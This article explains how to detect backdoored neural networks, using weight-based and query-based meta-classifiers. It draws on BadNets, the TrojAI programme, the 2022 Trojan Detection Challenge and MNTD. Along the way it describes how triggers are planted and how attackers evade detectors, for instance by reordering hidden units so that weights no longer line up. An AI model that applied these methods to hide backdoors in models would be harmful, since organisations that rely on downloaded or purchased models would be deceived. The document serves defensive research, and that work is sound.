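# Detecting backdoored neural networks from their weights or from their answers to queries

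## Backdoored models and detectors trained on other models

A neural network computes its answers using numbers called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the answers fit a set of examples. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, a backdoored network behaves much like a clean one. Many researchers call backdoors Trojans. Backdoors are a practical worry because most organisations use some models that others trained, which they download from public repositories, buy from vendors or adapt.

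Some defences train a classifier to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Each training example is a whole network, and researchers disagree about which information about each network to give the classifier.

### A stop sign with a sticker

The standard example comes from *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg attacked a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the training images, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to the signs, labelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the original and altered images. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified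 it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

An ordinary accuracy test barely reveals this, because the test images contain no stickers and so don't trigger the backdoor. On unaltered images, the backdoored network scored 89.3% on average, against 90.0% for the honestly trained one. A second version, with a picture of a flower as its trigger, scored 90.2%.

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes two goals for the attacker. The backdoored network should be about as accurate as a clean network on clean inputs, so that a buyer who tests it on such inputs notices nothing. It should also have a high attack success rate, which is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

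Testing with stickers would help a buyer only if they knew which sticker to use. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI programme, describes triggers as varied as a coloured polygon, a whole-image sepia tint and a short phrase in a text. Some polygons work only on one class of object or in one part of the image.

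### The detection task

A defender can look for backdoors in the training data, in the inputs a running model receives, or in the finished model. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examines the finished model, as did TrojAI, because a buyer often cannot see the data used to train a purchased network. In this setting, the defender receives one trained network, without its training data or any example of a trigger, and must decide whether it is backdoored. The defender may also have a small set of clean inputs of the kind the network handles, such as a few hundred pictures of traffic signs.

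It can be unclear whether a network is backdoored. A badly trained network may consistently misread one kind of sign with no attacker involved. Clean networks also have adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters after training to cause a mistake. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms of this sort were a major problem throughout TrojAI. The teams that built the test models tried to limit these false alarms by making every network as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could.

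Defenders also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access, the defender can read the model's structure and parameters, as anyone with the model file can. With black-box access, the defender can only send inputs and receive outputs, as when a company hosts the model and sells its predictions. Xu and colleagues assume the outputs are the probabilities that the model assigns to each class, which carry more information than a label alone. A detector that reads weights needs white-box access, while one that relies on outputs can work with either.

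### The meta-classifier recipe

A classifier whose input is a description of another model, and whose output is "clean" or "backdoored", is a meta-classifier. Researchers had already used the same idea to infer other hidden facts about a network, such as its internal structure or whether a given record was in its training data. For backdoors, Xu and colleagues set out the recipe in these steps:

1. Train a collection of networks on the same task as the suspect, some clean and some with backdoors that the defender plants. These are the shadow models f₁, …, fₘ, and each has a known label bᵢ.
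2. Choose a function 𝓕 that turns any network into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and apply it to each shadow model.
3. Train the meta-classifier on the pairs (𝓕(fᵢ), bᵢ), exactly as one would train a classifier on labelled pictures.
4. Compute 𝓕 for the suspect model and pass the result to the meta-classifier, which returns a score.

The shadow models need not be good at their task. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on a clean dataset 2% the size of the suspect's training set, even though this could make them perform much worse than the suspect. Variety among the planted backdoors matters more because the defender does not know what the real attacker did, so they drew the backdoor settings at random from a broad distribution. They also tried training the detector only on clean networks and flagging any suspect that looked different, which worked well in some cases and failed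 in others.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 are routine, though computationally demanding. The disagreement is over step 2, because the meta-classifier can use only what 𝓕 preserves. The most literal choice is to use the raw weights, listing all the parameters in their stored order. This discards nothing, but the list often contains tens or hundreds of millions of numbers, and the defender has perhaps a few hundred networks to learn from. A second choice is to compute summaries of the weights, such as the size of each layer's parameters. A third is to leave out the weights and record the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs, which gives a vector of query features. A backdoor must be present in the weights in some form, since they produce the behaviour, but whether a classifier can find it there from a limited number of examples is an empirical question.

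### Random starts and shared ancestors

How well a detector trained on some networks works on others depends heavily on the weights the networks started from. Two networks trained from scratch on the same data, each starting from random weights, can behave alike but have very different parameters, partly because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary.

Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network on new data, and usually changes its weights only a little. If all the suspect models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, their weights stay roughly aligned, so the weight at a given position plays much the same role in each model. The defender can also subtract the weights of the pretrained network, called the reference model, and examine only the changes.

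Reese and colleagues found that backdoors were significantly easier to detect from weights when the models were fine-tuned from a single source. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that activates a suspected backdoor, did better on models trained from scratch. A high score for a weight-based detector is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind of model it was tested on.

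### Scoring a detector

Most results in this field are AUC (area under the curve) values. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean models the scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The backdoored model has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of a backdoored and a clean model, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

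AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the detector divided all six scores by ten, the AUC would still be 0.89, but a defender who flagged models scoring 0.5 or more would pass every model as clean. TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which severely penalises badly calibrated probabilities. A score of 0.9 for a clean model gives a loss of −ln(0.1), about 2.3, and a score of 1.0 gives an infinite loss. Teams responded by spending their time on calibration and clipping their scores away from 0 and 1, and the programme eventually made AUC its main measure.

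The AUC also does not reflect how rare backdoors are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. On a test set that is half backdoored, about 95% of its alarms would be correct. In a repository where one model in a thousand has a backdoor, it would raise about 55 false alarms for each true one.

### TrojAI

Two public collections of labelled networks supply much of the evidence. The larger comes from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which sponsors research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started work in 2020, extended it in 2022 and published the final report in January 2026. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. The evaluation teams trained 19,264 networks, about half of them with backdoors. The networks range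 from cybersecurity classifiers of a few layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

The programme's web page, NIST's *TrojAI* (2019), uses the stop sign with a sticker as its motivating example, and the first round of models also dealt with traffic signs. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes that round, which had 1,000 classifiers of artificial traffic signs in three standard architectures. All were more than 99% accurate, and half were backdoored. Each model came in a folder with its parameters, a label for whether it was backdoored, and some clean example images. Because of a software bug, four of the models labelled as backdoored contained no trigger.

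Each detection round worked in broadly the same way. The evaluators published a labelled training set, which teams could use in place of shadow models, and kept a test set private. Teams submitted detectors as self-contained software packages. NIST ran these on machines without internet access and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams could resubmit roughly every twelve hours, and so could tune their detectors to the test set by trial and error. NIST kept a further holdout set to measure the effect of this tuning.

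The evaluators deliberately shrank the training sets over the years because they wanted detectors that could cope with little data. A sentiment-classification round in March 2021 had 1,656 labelled models, while later language-model rounds had about a dozen, which leaves a meta-classifier very little to learn from.

### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The second collection comes from a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes 3,000 networks in the detection track, half of them backdoored, split equally into training, validation and test sets. The networks classify images from four standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), two sets of small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The training set has 250 labelled networks for each dataset. Half of the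 backdoors use a small patch as the trigger, and half blend a faint pattern into the whole image. Entrants could not train extra backdoored networks, a rule meant to keep teams with more computing power from gaining an advantage. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), a paper on a later competition, reports that at most 18 teams took part in the detection task.

The organisers designed these backdoors to be hard to find. They fine-tuned each backdoor into a clean network, using training penalties to keep the backdoored network similar to clean ones. They also trained each backdoor to respond to its exact trigger and ignore near misses. A separate track asked entrants to build backdoors that evaded a set of known detectors, with the lowest AUC winning. Some entries pushed the AUC of two detectors below 0.5. The organisers pointed out that a defender could have detected those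 networks better than chance by reversing the score.

The table below shows how the models in each collection began. It draws on Reese and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues, and *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which tested one weight-based detector on both collections.

| Models | Labelled training models | Starting weights |
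|---|---|---|
| TrojAI image classification, 2020 | 1,000 to 1,104 per round | Random |
| TrojAI object detection, 2022–2023 | 144 and 121 | Public pretrained models |
| TrojAI language tasks, 2022–2023 | 210 and 120 | Public pretrained models |
| TrojAI game-playing agents, 2023 | 238 and 222 | Random |
| TrojAI large language models, 2024 | 12 and 11 | Pretrained models |
| 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge | 1,000 (250 per dataset) | Random for clean networks; clean networks for backdoored ones |

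Huster and colleagues class all of the challenge's models (last row) as starting from random weights, while the organisers write that they fine-tuned the backdoored ones from clean networks. The two accounts are compatible if each clean network started from random weights, so that the models don't all derive from a single pretrained one. But unless the challenge's clean networks also had a matching extra round of training, a detector that reads weights might be picking up traces of the fine-tuning as well as traces of the backdoor.

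## Why a backdoor is hard to read from a plain list of weights

A backdoor is hard to find in raw weights because a number's position in the list often has no fixed meaning. The third unit of a layer may learn to recognise the sticker on a stop sign in one training run, and the ninetieth unit may do so in the next, yet the two networks can still give the same answer to every input. A classifier that checks for the backdoor at one place in the list will find it in some networks and miss it in others.

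### One network, many lists

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The input x₁ measures how much a photograph looks like a stop sign, and x₂ is 1 if the sign has a yellow sticker and 0 if it doesn't. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The output y is a weighted sum of the two units, and a positive y means "stop sign". Suppose that training produced this network:

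y = 1·ReLU(2x₁ + 0x₂) − 2·ReLU(0x₁ + 3x₂)

Unit A, on the left, does the ordinary work, and unit B is the backdoor. A clean stop sign (x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0) gives y = 2. The same sign with a sticker gives 2 − 6 = −4, so the network no longer recognises it. The raw weights are A's incoming weights, then B's, then the two outgoing weights:

[2, 0, 0, 3, 1, −2]

Now swap the two units and move their connections with them:

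[0, 3, 2, 0, −2, 1]

This reordering, called a hidden-unit permutation, changes all six entries in the list. The outputs are still 2 and −4, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

The distance between two lists is a poor guide to whether the networks behave alike. Setting B's outgoing weight to zero removes the backdoor and gives the list [2, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0], which is a distance of 2 from the original. The reordered copy still has the backdoor, but its distance from the original is √44, or about 6.6. In *Classifying the Classifier*, Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) warn that two real networks trained with different settings may also be closer together than two trained with the same settings.

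ReLU networks have a second symmetry. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c doesn't change the output. With c = 10 for unit B, the list becomes [2, 0, 0, 30, 1, −0.2], and a stop sign with a sticker still gives 2 − 0.2 × 30 = −4. Each unit can have its own c, so infinitely many lists describe the same network.

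Rescaling is probably a smaller problem than reordering in practice. The usual random starts give the units in a layer weights of similar size, and many training methods penalise large weights, which discourages extreme imbalances. Nothing comparable favours one ordering of the units over another. If the starting weights in a layer all come from the same distribution, every ordering is equally likely at the start. Ordinary training treats the units alike, so this remains true at the end. Huster et al. and Reese et al. both describe the effect of this random ordering on a weight-based detector as noise.

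### What a linear classifier can use

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the list by a coefficient and adds up the results to get a score. For a hidden layer with n units, let uᵢ be the vector of all the weights attached to unit i, both incoming and outgoing, and let aᵢ be the vector of coefficients for those weights. The score is

s = a₁·u₁ + a₂·u₂ + … + aₙ·uₙ + b

All the orderings of a network compute the same function, so ideally they would all get the same score. Suppose a classifier achieves this. Swapping units i and j must then leave the score unchanged:

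aᵢ·uᵢ + aⱼ·uⱼ = aᵢ·uⱼ + aⱼ·uᵢ

Rearranging gives (aᵢ − aⱼ)·(uᵢ − uⱼ) = 0. This has to hold for every possible network, including one in which uᵢ − uⱼ happens to equal aᵢ − aⱼ. For that network the left side is the squared length of aᵢ − aⱼ, which is zero only if aᵢ and aⱼ are equal. The same argument works for every pair of units, so all of them must share one vector of coefficients, a, and the score reduces to

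s = a·(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) + b

The classifier can therefore use only the sums of the weights across units. In the stop-sign network, the weights from x₁ sum to 2, the weights from x₂ sum to 3 and the outgoing weights sum to −1. The network with the list [3, 3, −1, 0, 1, −2] has the same sums but no backdoor. It outputs 3 for a clean stop sign and 6 for one with a sticker. Any linear classifier that gives reordered copies of a network the same score must also give this network the same score as the backdoored one.

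Training can give a classifier unequal coefficients, so that it scores reordered copies of a network differently. Unequal coefficients don't help if the orderings are random. Each aᵢ is the average coefficient vector plus a deviation dᵢ, and the deviations sum to zero. Averaged over all orderings of a network, clean or backdoored, the deviations contribute nothing to the score, so they add noise without moving the two groups apart. With few training models and many weights, however, some deviations will separate the training models by chance, and a classifier that relies on them will fail on new models.

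### The orderings of a small real network

The networks researchers test are much larger than this example. One of the smallest is the digit classifier that Xu and colleagues used for MNIST. It has two convolutional layers, whose units are filters that apply the same few weights all over the image, followed by a hidden layer of 512 ordinary units and an output for each digit. Each output stands for a particular digit, so the outputs have a fixed order, but the filters and hidden units can be in any order within their layer.

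| Layer | Parameters | Possible orderings of its units |
|---|---|---|
| 16 filters, 5 × 5 | 416 | 16! ≈ 2 × 10¹³ |
| 32 filters, 5 × 5 | 12,832 | 32! ≈ 3 × 10³⁵ |
| 512 hidden units | 262,656 | 512! ≈ 3 × 10¹¹⁶⁶ |
| 10 outputs | 5,130 | 1 |
| Whole network | 281,034 | about 10¹²¹⁵ |

The last line multiplies the number of possible orderings within each layer, because one can reorder each layer independently. Every trained version of this network has about 10¹²¹⁵ equivalent lists of weights, before counting any rescaling.

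The linear argument applies to each hidden layer. In the second convolutional layer, for example, a weight's coefficient can depend on the weight's position within the 5 × 5 filter but not on which channels it connects. That layer's 12,832 parameters therefore reduce to 25 sums of weights and one sum of biases (the constants that units add to their inputs). For the whole network, a linear classifier that ignores ordering can use only 89 numbers instead of 281,034.

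Xu and colleagues trained their detector on 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored networks, or one network for every 69 parameters. They described each network by its outputs, which avoided the ordering problem. Training these small networks took about 14 hours on one graphics card, at roughly 12 seconds each, and larger architectures would take far longer. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge and the TrojAI rounds supplied far fewer labelled networks.

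A meta-classifier cannot memorise all the orderings, so it must either learn that order doesn't matter or find a signal that reordering doesn't change. The large number of orderings does not by itself make learning impossible, since image classifiers learn despite the vast number of possible pictures.

### Deep classifiers and the shortage of examples

A deep classifier can in principle represent the right rule, because it can do more than add up weights. ReLU units can compare two numbers, since q + ReLU(p − q) equals the larger of p and q. With enough comparisons, a network could sort a layer's weights into increasing order, and the original order of the units would then no longer matter.

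The digit classifier's hidden layer of 512 units has 262,144 connection weights, and a bitonic sorter, a textbook sorting circuit, would need about 22 million comparisons in 171 successive stages to put them in order. A meta-classifier might get by with a cruder method, but it would have to learn it from a few thousand labels, each only "clean" or "backdoored". In *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024) consider the arbitrary order of the units a more fundamental obstacle than the number of weights, and they note that standard dense and convolutional networks have no built-in way to account for it.

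A defender can help the classifier by adding reordered copies of each training network with the same label, much as image classifiers are trained on mirrored photographs. Kahana and colleagues note that some researchers do this. The copies take little compute to make because they need no further training. However, they contain no new backdoors, and any practical number of them covers a negligible share of the possible orderings, so the classifier still has to generalise.

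Some of the evidence on how deep classifiers handle a list of weights comes from older work on other hidden facts about networks. In *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs*, Ganju (2018) tried to infer facts about a network's training data, such as whether the dataset was biased, from the network's parameters and architecture alone. Ganju compared three ways of preparing the parameters: sorting and normalising the list, treating the network as a graph, and treating it as a group of unordered sets. All three revealed more about the training data than the unprepared parameters did, and the sets worked best. The tests used synthetic data, US census records and MNIST.

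In a larger experiment, reported in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues trained about 120,000 small image classifiers with widely varying settings, then tried to predict each one's test accuracy without running it. One set of predictors received all 4,970 of a network's parameters as a flat list. Another received 56 summary statistics: the mean, variance and five percentiles of the weights and of the biases in each of the four layers. The table shows R² scores for networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, with the predictors fitted to 15,000 such networks. A score of 1 is perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

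| Predictor | All 4,970 parameters | 56 statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.662 | 0.727 |
| Boosted decision trees | 0.970 | 0.984 |
| Deep network | 0.954 | 0.980 |

Every predictor did better with the statistics than with the full list of weights, although the statistics can be computed from that list. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest two reasons. Percentiles require sorting, which these predictors presumably could not do, and learning from a shorter input usually takes fewer examples. Consistent with the second reason, the deep network scored 0.968 when it received only the 170 parameters of the final layer, which was higher than its score with all the weights.

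The experiment also counts against the strongest claims about ordering. These networks have three hidden layers of 16 filters, which allow about 10⁴⁰ orderings, yet two of the predictors still reached R² values above 0.95 using the flat list. One such predictor seems to have relied more on the overall spread of values in the convolutional layers than on how they were connected. When the researchers shuffled the parameters within those layers, the accuracy it predicted changed by less than 0.05 on average, although such a shuffle would normally ruin a network's performance.

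Eilertsen and colleagues got encouraging results from raw weights on a different task, predicting how a network had been trained. They trained a deep classifier on the weights of about 2,000 small image classifiers, each with 92,868 parameters. It identified the dataset, the optimiser and most other settings fairly accurately, but not the batch size. A linear classifier using 480 layer-by-layer statistics was nearly as accurate. In a related test, a deep classifier could recover much of this information from 5,000 consecutive weights taken from a random place in the network.

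Training settings and overall accuracy leave traces throughout a network, which a classifier can detect without knowing what each unit does. A backdoor need not leave such widespread traces, because it may depend on how a few units connect. A competent attacker also matches the accuracy and training settings of a clean network. Success at predicting accuracy or training settings from raw weights is therefore only weak evidence that raw weights will reveal backdoors.

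### The same detector with and without sorting

Huster and colleagues ran the cleanest test on backdoors. Their detector uses logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. They tested two versions, which differed only in whether they sorted the values within each tensor (a block of parameters, such as one layer's weight matrix) or kept them in their stored order. Both versions also rescaled each tensor and selected the 1,000 most informative positions, so even the unsorted version did not use completely raw weights.

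Sorting the stop-sign network's incoming weights, [2, 0, 0, 3], gives [0, 0, 2, 3]. Sorting those of the reordered copy, [0, 3, 2, 0], gives the same list. The clean network with the same sums gives [−1, 0, 3, 3], so sorting can distinguish two networks that sums cannot. However, sorting discards which weights belong to the same unit. It also doesn't undo rescaling, since multiplying unit B's incoming weights by ten changes the sorted list to [0, 0, 2, 30].

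The table shows the AUC for two collections of networks. The networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge did not start from a shared pretrained model. The TrojAI networks come from a September 2022 image-classification round, for which the evaluators fine-tuned standard pretrained models.

| Collection | Dataset | Architecture | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge | MNIST | Small convolutional network | 0.54 | 0.87 |
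| 2022 challenge | CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| 2022 challenge | CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2022 challenge | GTSRB | Vision transformer | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI, 2022 | Cityscapes | MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| TrojAI, 2022 | Cityscapes | ResNet | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| TrojAI, 2022 | Cityscapes | Vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

On the MNIST and traffic-sign networks, the detector did about as well as chance with unsorted weights. Sorting the same weights raised the AUC to 0.87 and 0.90, so the weights contained a usable signal that this classifier could not pick up when they were in arbitrary order. The values for the challenge networks are somewhat uncertain, because Huster and colleagues had labels for only 250 networks per dataset and averaged over repeated trials with 10% of them held out. An AUC of 0.44 is probably no different from 0.5, but the gain from sorting is too large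 to be noise.

The CIFAR-100 networks do not fit this pattern. They also lacked a shared ancestor, yet the unsorted detector separated the backdoored ones from the clean ones perfectly. The paper does not explain why, but the extra training that produced the backdoored networks may have changed the overall size or average value of the weights in a layer. Such a change would show up at every position, whatever the order of the units.

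Huster and colleagues also trained 400 networks from random weights on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Some were clean, and the others had a backdoor triggered by either a checkerboard or a watermark. The backdoors always worked, and the backdoored networks were as accurate as the clean ones, at 90% for a three-layer fully connected network and 93% for a five-layer convolutional one. With sorted weights, 20 training networks were enough for the detector to reach an AUC above 0.95 on both architectures. Without sorting, the detector did very poorly, especially on the convolutional networks.

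The unsorted detector can still work on networks that start from random weights. On TrojAI's two rounds of game-playing agents, which also started from random weights, it scored 1.00 and 0.89 on the hidden test sets, against 1.00 and 0.87 with sorting. Perhaps these backdoors also changed the weights broadly, or perhaps the agents had more in common at the start than "random" suggests.

### Why a shared ancestor helps

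The lower half of the table shows the opposite effect. On networks fine-tuned from pretrained models, sorting reduced the detector's AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 on ResNet and from 0.98 to 0.81 on the vision transformer.

If unit 37 of the pretrained model responds to red edges, it probably still does in each fine-tuned copy. The linear argument against raw weights depends on all orderings of the units being equally likely. The fine-tuned copies have essentially the same ordering, so a classifier can usefully give each position its own coefficient.

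Sorting then removes useful information. Suppose a certain weight is close to 0.010 in every clean model and close to 0.030 in every backdoored one. In stored order, that weight alone separates the two groups. In a sorted list of a million weights, many others lie between 0.010 and 0.030, so changing this one from 0.010 to 0.030 barely alters the list. Huster and colleagues offer a similar explanation: models with a common ancestor represent concepts in similar ways, and sorting destroys some of what they share.

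The size of this loss is uncertain. On the hidden test set for the same TrojAI round, the detector reached an AUC of 0.99 with or without sorting, though sorting raised the cross-entropy from 0.10 to 0.14. In a 2022 round on object detection, the AUC was 0.96 either way. In a later round on language models that answer questions, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. Sorting can therefore be harmless or quite harmful on fine-tuned models, but it was essential on most of the challenge's networks.

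An attacker who has fine-tuned a backdoor into a public model can reorder its hidden units before releasing it. The released model would give the same outputs as before, but its weights would no longer line up with those of other fine-tuned copies, and a detector trained on those copies could fail if it does not sort the units first. If the original model is available, the defender can match each unit to its closest counterpart there and restore the order. The mismatch would be suspicious, since ordinary fine-tuning does not shuffle units.

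### Small networks that plain classifiers could separate

A collection of very small networks may be the best counterexample to the claim that backdoors are hard to read from raw weights. In *MLDS*, Clemens (2021) used thousands of volunteers' home computers to train networks that imitate five simple machines, each with eight input signals and eight outputs. A second set imitated the same machines with a backdoor that inverted the next three outputs after a particular sequence of three commands. All the networks had the same architecture, with 4,364 parameters in layers 12 units wide.

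Clemens put each network's weights into one flat list, without sorting or aligning them, and trained six standard classifiers with default settings. For each machine, the training set had 800 clean and 800 backdoored networks. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the six; guessing gives 50%.

| Machine | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EightBit | 78% | 99% |
| SingleDirect | 81% | 100% |
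| SimpleXOR | 85% | 99% |
| Parity | 55% | 71% |
| SingleInvert | 48% | 55% |

Clemens reports high accuracy for most classifiers on four of the five machines, but the figures support that for only three. The results for Parity are better than guessing but too weak for a practical detector, and those for SingleInvert are close to chance.

Even so, three successes with flat lists need explaining, because the units in four recurrent layers of 12 can be ordered in more than 10³⁴ ways. Shared initial weights would explain them, since weights at the same position would then be comparable across networks, but Clemens does not say whether the networks had them. When Clemens plotted the lists in two dimensions, they clustered by machine, which could reflect shared initial weights or a broad difference between the weights that each machine requires.

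Naive Bayes had the highest accuracy on the three machines where detection worked, which fits the idea of a broad difference. It considers each weight separately and adds up the evidence. In its usual form for continuous data, it compares both the average and the spread of each weight in the two groups. If the weights of backdoored networks were slightly larger in magnitude overall, each position would provide a little evidence, and thousands of positions together could be decisive even with the units in random order. A linear classifier would largely miss such a difference if the larger positive and negative weights cancelled out in its sums.

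The size of these networks may matter too. Huster and colleagues suspect that a backdoor leaves clearer signs in a network with little spare capacity, because more of the network has to change to accommodate it. A network with layers of 12 units, trained until it imitates its machine almost perfectly, has far less spare capacity than a large image classifier.

To distinguish the two explanations, one could randomly reorder the hidden units of every MLDS network, which leaves its behaviour unchanged, and train the same classifiers again. If their accuracy collapsed, the original classifiers had relied on the positions of particular weights, which would point to the networks having started from the same weights. If their accuracy held up, the backdoor had changed the weights broadly enough to be detected in any order.

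## Describing a model by its answers to chosen queries

Reordering a network's hidden units changes its list of weights but not its answers. A defender can therefore avoid the ordering problem by using query features, which are the model's answers to a fixed set of inputs, instead of the weights.

### Why outputs have no ordering problem

The small stop-sign network shows the difference. Suppose the defender sends it and its variants two queries, a clean stop sign (1, 0) and a stop sign with a sticker (1, 1).

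| Network | Raw weights | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | [2, 0, 0, 3, 1, −2] | [2, −4] |
| Backdoored, units swapped | [0, 3, 2, 0, −2, 1] | [2, −4] |
| Backdoored, unit B rescaled | [2, 0, 0, 30, 1, −0.2] | [2, −4] |
| Backdoor removed | [2, 0, 0, 3, 1, 0] | [2, 2] |
| Clean, same sums of weights | [3, 3, −1, 0, 1, −2] | [3, 6] |

The three backdoored networks have different weights but identical answers, and the sign of the second answer separates them from the clean ones. The example is too easy, because the second query contains the trigger, which a real defender does not know.

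Kahana and colleagues point out that inputs and outputs, unlike hidden units, come in a fixed order. The top-left pixel always has the same place in the input, and the third output always stands for the same class. The vector is also short. A model with ten classes gives ten numbers per query, so ten queries give 100 numbers, however many parameters the model has. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) adds that networks can differ in depth, number of units and activation function, in which case their answers still form lists of the same length but their weights don't.

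Kahana and colleagues compare examining a model to analyzing unknown software, where an analyst can read the code or run the program and watch what it does. They argue that running the program often works better. But a malicious program can wait for a particular condition before it does anything unusual, so querying a model may similarly miss a backdoor.

Query features require the outputs to mean the same thing in every model. Kahana and colleagues give the example of a repository in which each classifier has its own set of classes, or the same classes in a different order, so the models' feature vectors are not comparable.

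### How MNTD plants its practice backdoors

Xu and colleagues call their detector Meta Neural Trojan Detection, or MNTD. To plant backdoors in the shadow models, it uses one formula that covers many kinds of trigger:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

Here x is a clean input, t is the trigger pattern, m is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and α is the trigger's transparency. The formula applies to each pixel separately. The altered input x′ gets the attacker's chosen label instead of its true one.

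If a pixel has brightness 0.2 and the trigger has brightness 1.0 at that point, an opaque trigger (α = 0) raises the pixel to 1.0 inside the mask, while a faint one with α = 0.8 raises it to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.36. Outside the mask, the pixel stays at 0.2. A small mask with α = 0 gives a patch like the sticker on the stop sign. A mask over the whole image with a high α blends a faint pattern into the picture.

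For each backdoored shadow model, MNTD randomly chooses the mask, pattern, transparency, target label and share of training examples to poison (5% to 50%). Xu and colleagues call this jumbo learning. For images, one trigger in five covers the whole picture. The others are squares of 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 pixels at random positions, and most are partly transparent. Triggers for the other kinds of data include a fraction of a second of sound, a few hours of electricity readings and a one- or two-word phrase.

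Each task had its own 2,048 backdoored and 2,048 clean shadow models. The clean ones differed only in their random starting weights.

### Tuning the queries

MNTD sends k queries to a model f and joins the outputs end to end:

𝓕(f) = [f(x₁) ‖ f(x₂) ‖ … ‖ f(xₖ)]

The experiments used k = 10. The meta-classifier, a two-layer fully connected network, turns this vector into a score for how likely the model is to have a backdoor.

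The easiest way to choose the queries is to draw them at random and train only the meta-classifier. Xu and colleagues found that this worked moderately well, but clean and backdoored models give similar answers to most inputs. MNTD therefore chooses the queries and the meta-classifier's parameters θ together, to minimise the total error on the shadow models:

minimise over x₁, …, xₖ and θ:  Σᵢ L(META(𝓕(fᵢ); θ), bᵢ)

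L is the cross-entropy loss, and bᵢ records whether shadow model fᵢ has a backdoor. Training goes as follows:

1. Start with ten queries of random noise.
2. Send them through the shadow models and join each model's outputs.
3. Score each vector with the meta-classifier and compute the loss.
4. Work out how a small change to each query value and each meta-classifier parameter would alter the loss.
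5. Adjust both in the direction that reduces the loss, leaving the shadow models unchanged, and repeat from step 2.

For digit images of 28 × 28 pixels, this process adjusts 7,840 pixel values as well as the meta-classifier.

Step 4 is the reason that tuning needs the shadow models' parameters. The effect of a query on the loss passes through the shadow models, so the gradient for query xⱼ is

Σᵢ Jᵢ(xⱼ)ᵀ gᵢⱼ

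The vector gᵢⱼ describes how the loss changes with model i's answer to that query. The matrix Jᵢ describes how each output of the model changes with each pixel, so for a digit classifier it has 10 rows and 784 columns. Backpropagation computes this product efficiently but requires the model's parameters, which the defender has for the shadow models because it trained them. The defender tunes the queries without using the suspect model, then sends it the ten finished queries and needs only its outputs.

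Gradient descent cannot tune text queries directly, because it works by small steps and words are discrete. For their film-review classifier, Xu and colleagues instead tuned the queries in the embedding layer, where the network represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. A tuned vector may not match any real word, so the defender must insert it directly into the suspect model. This requires white-box access to the embedding layer, which a company that accepts only typed text would not allow.

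### Results on familiar kinds of backdoor

In the main tests, the suspects' backdoors resembled those of the shadow models, though no suspect had exactly the same settings as a shadow model. The table shows AUC values. The last column gives the best result that any of four earlier detectors achieved on each task: Activation Clustering, Neural Cleanse, Spectral Signatures or STRIP.

| Task | Trigger | MNTD | MNTD, clean models only | Best earlier detector |
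|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Patch | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Digits (MNIST) | Blended | 1.00 | 0.50 or less | 0.90 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Patch | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Blended | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Spoken commands | Short sound | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Spoken commands | Blended | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Electricity use | A few hours | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
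| Electricity use | Blended | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
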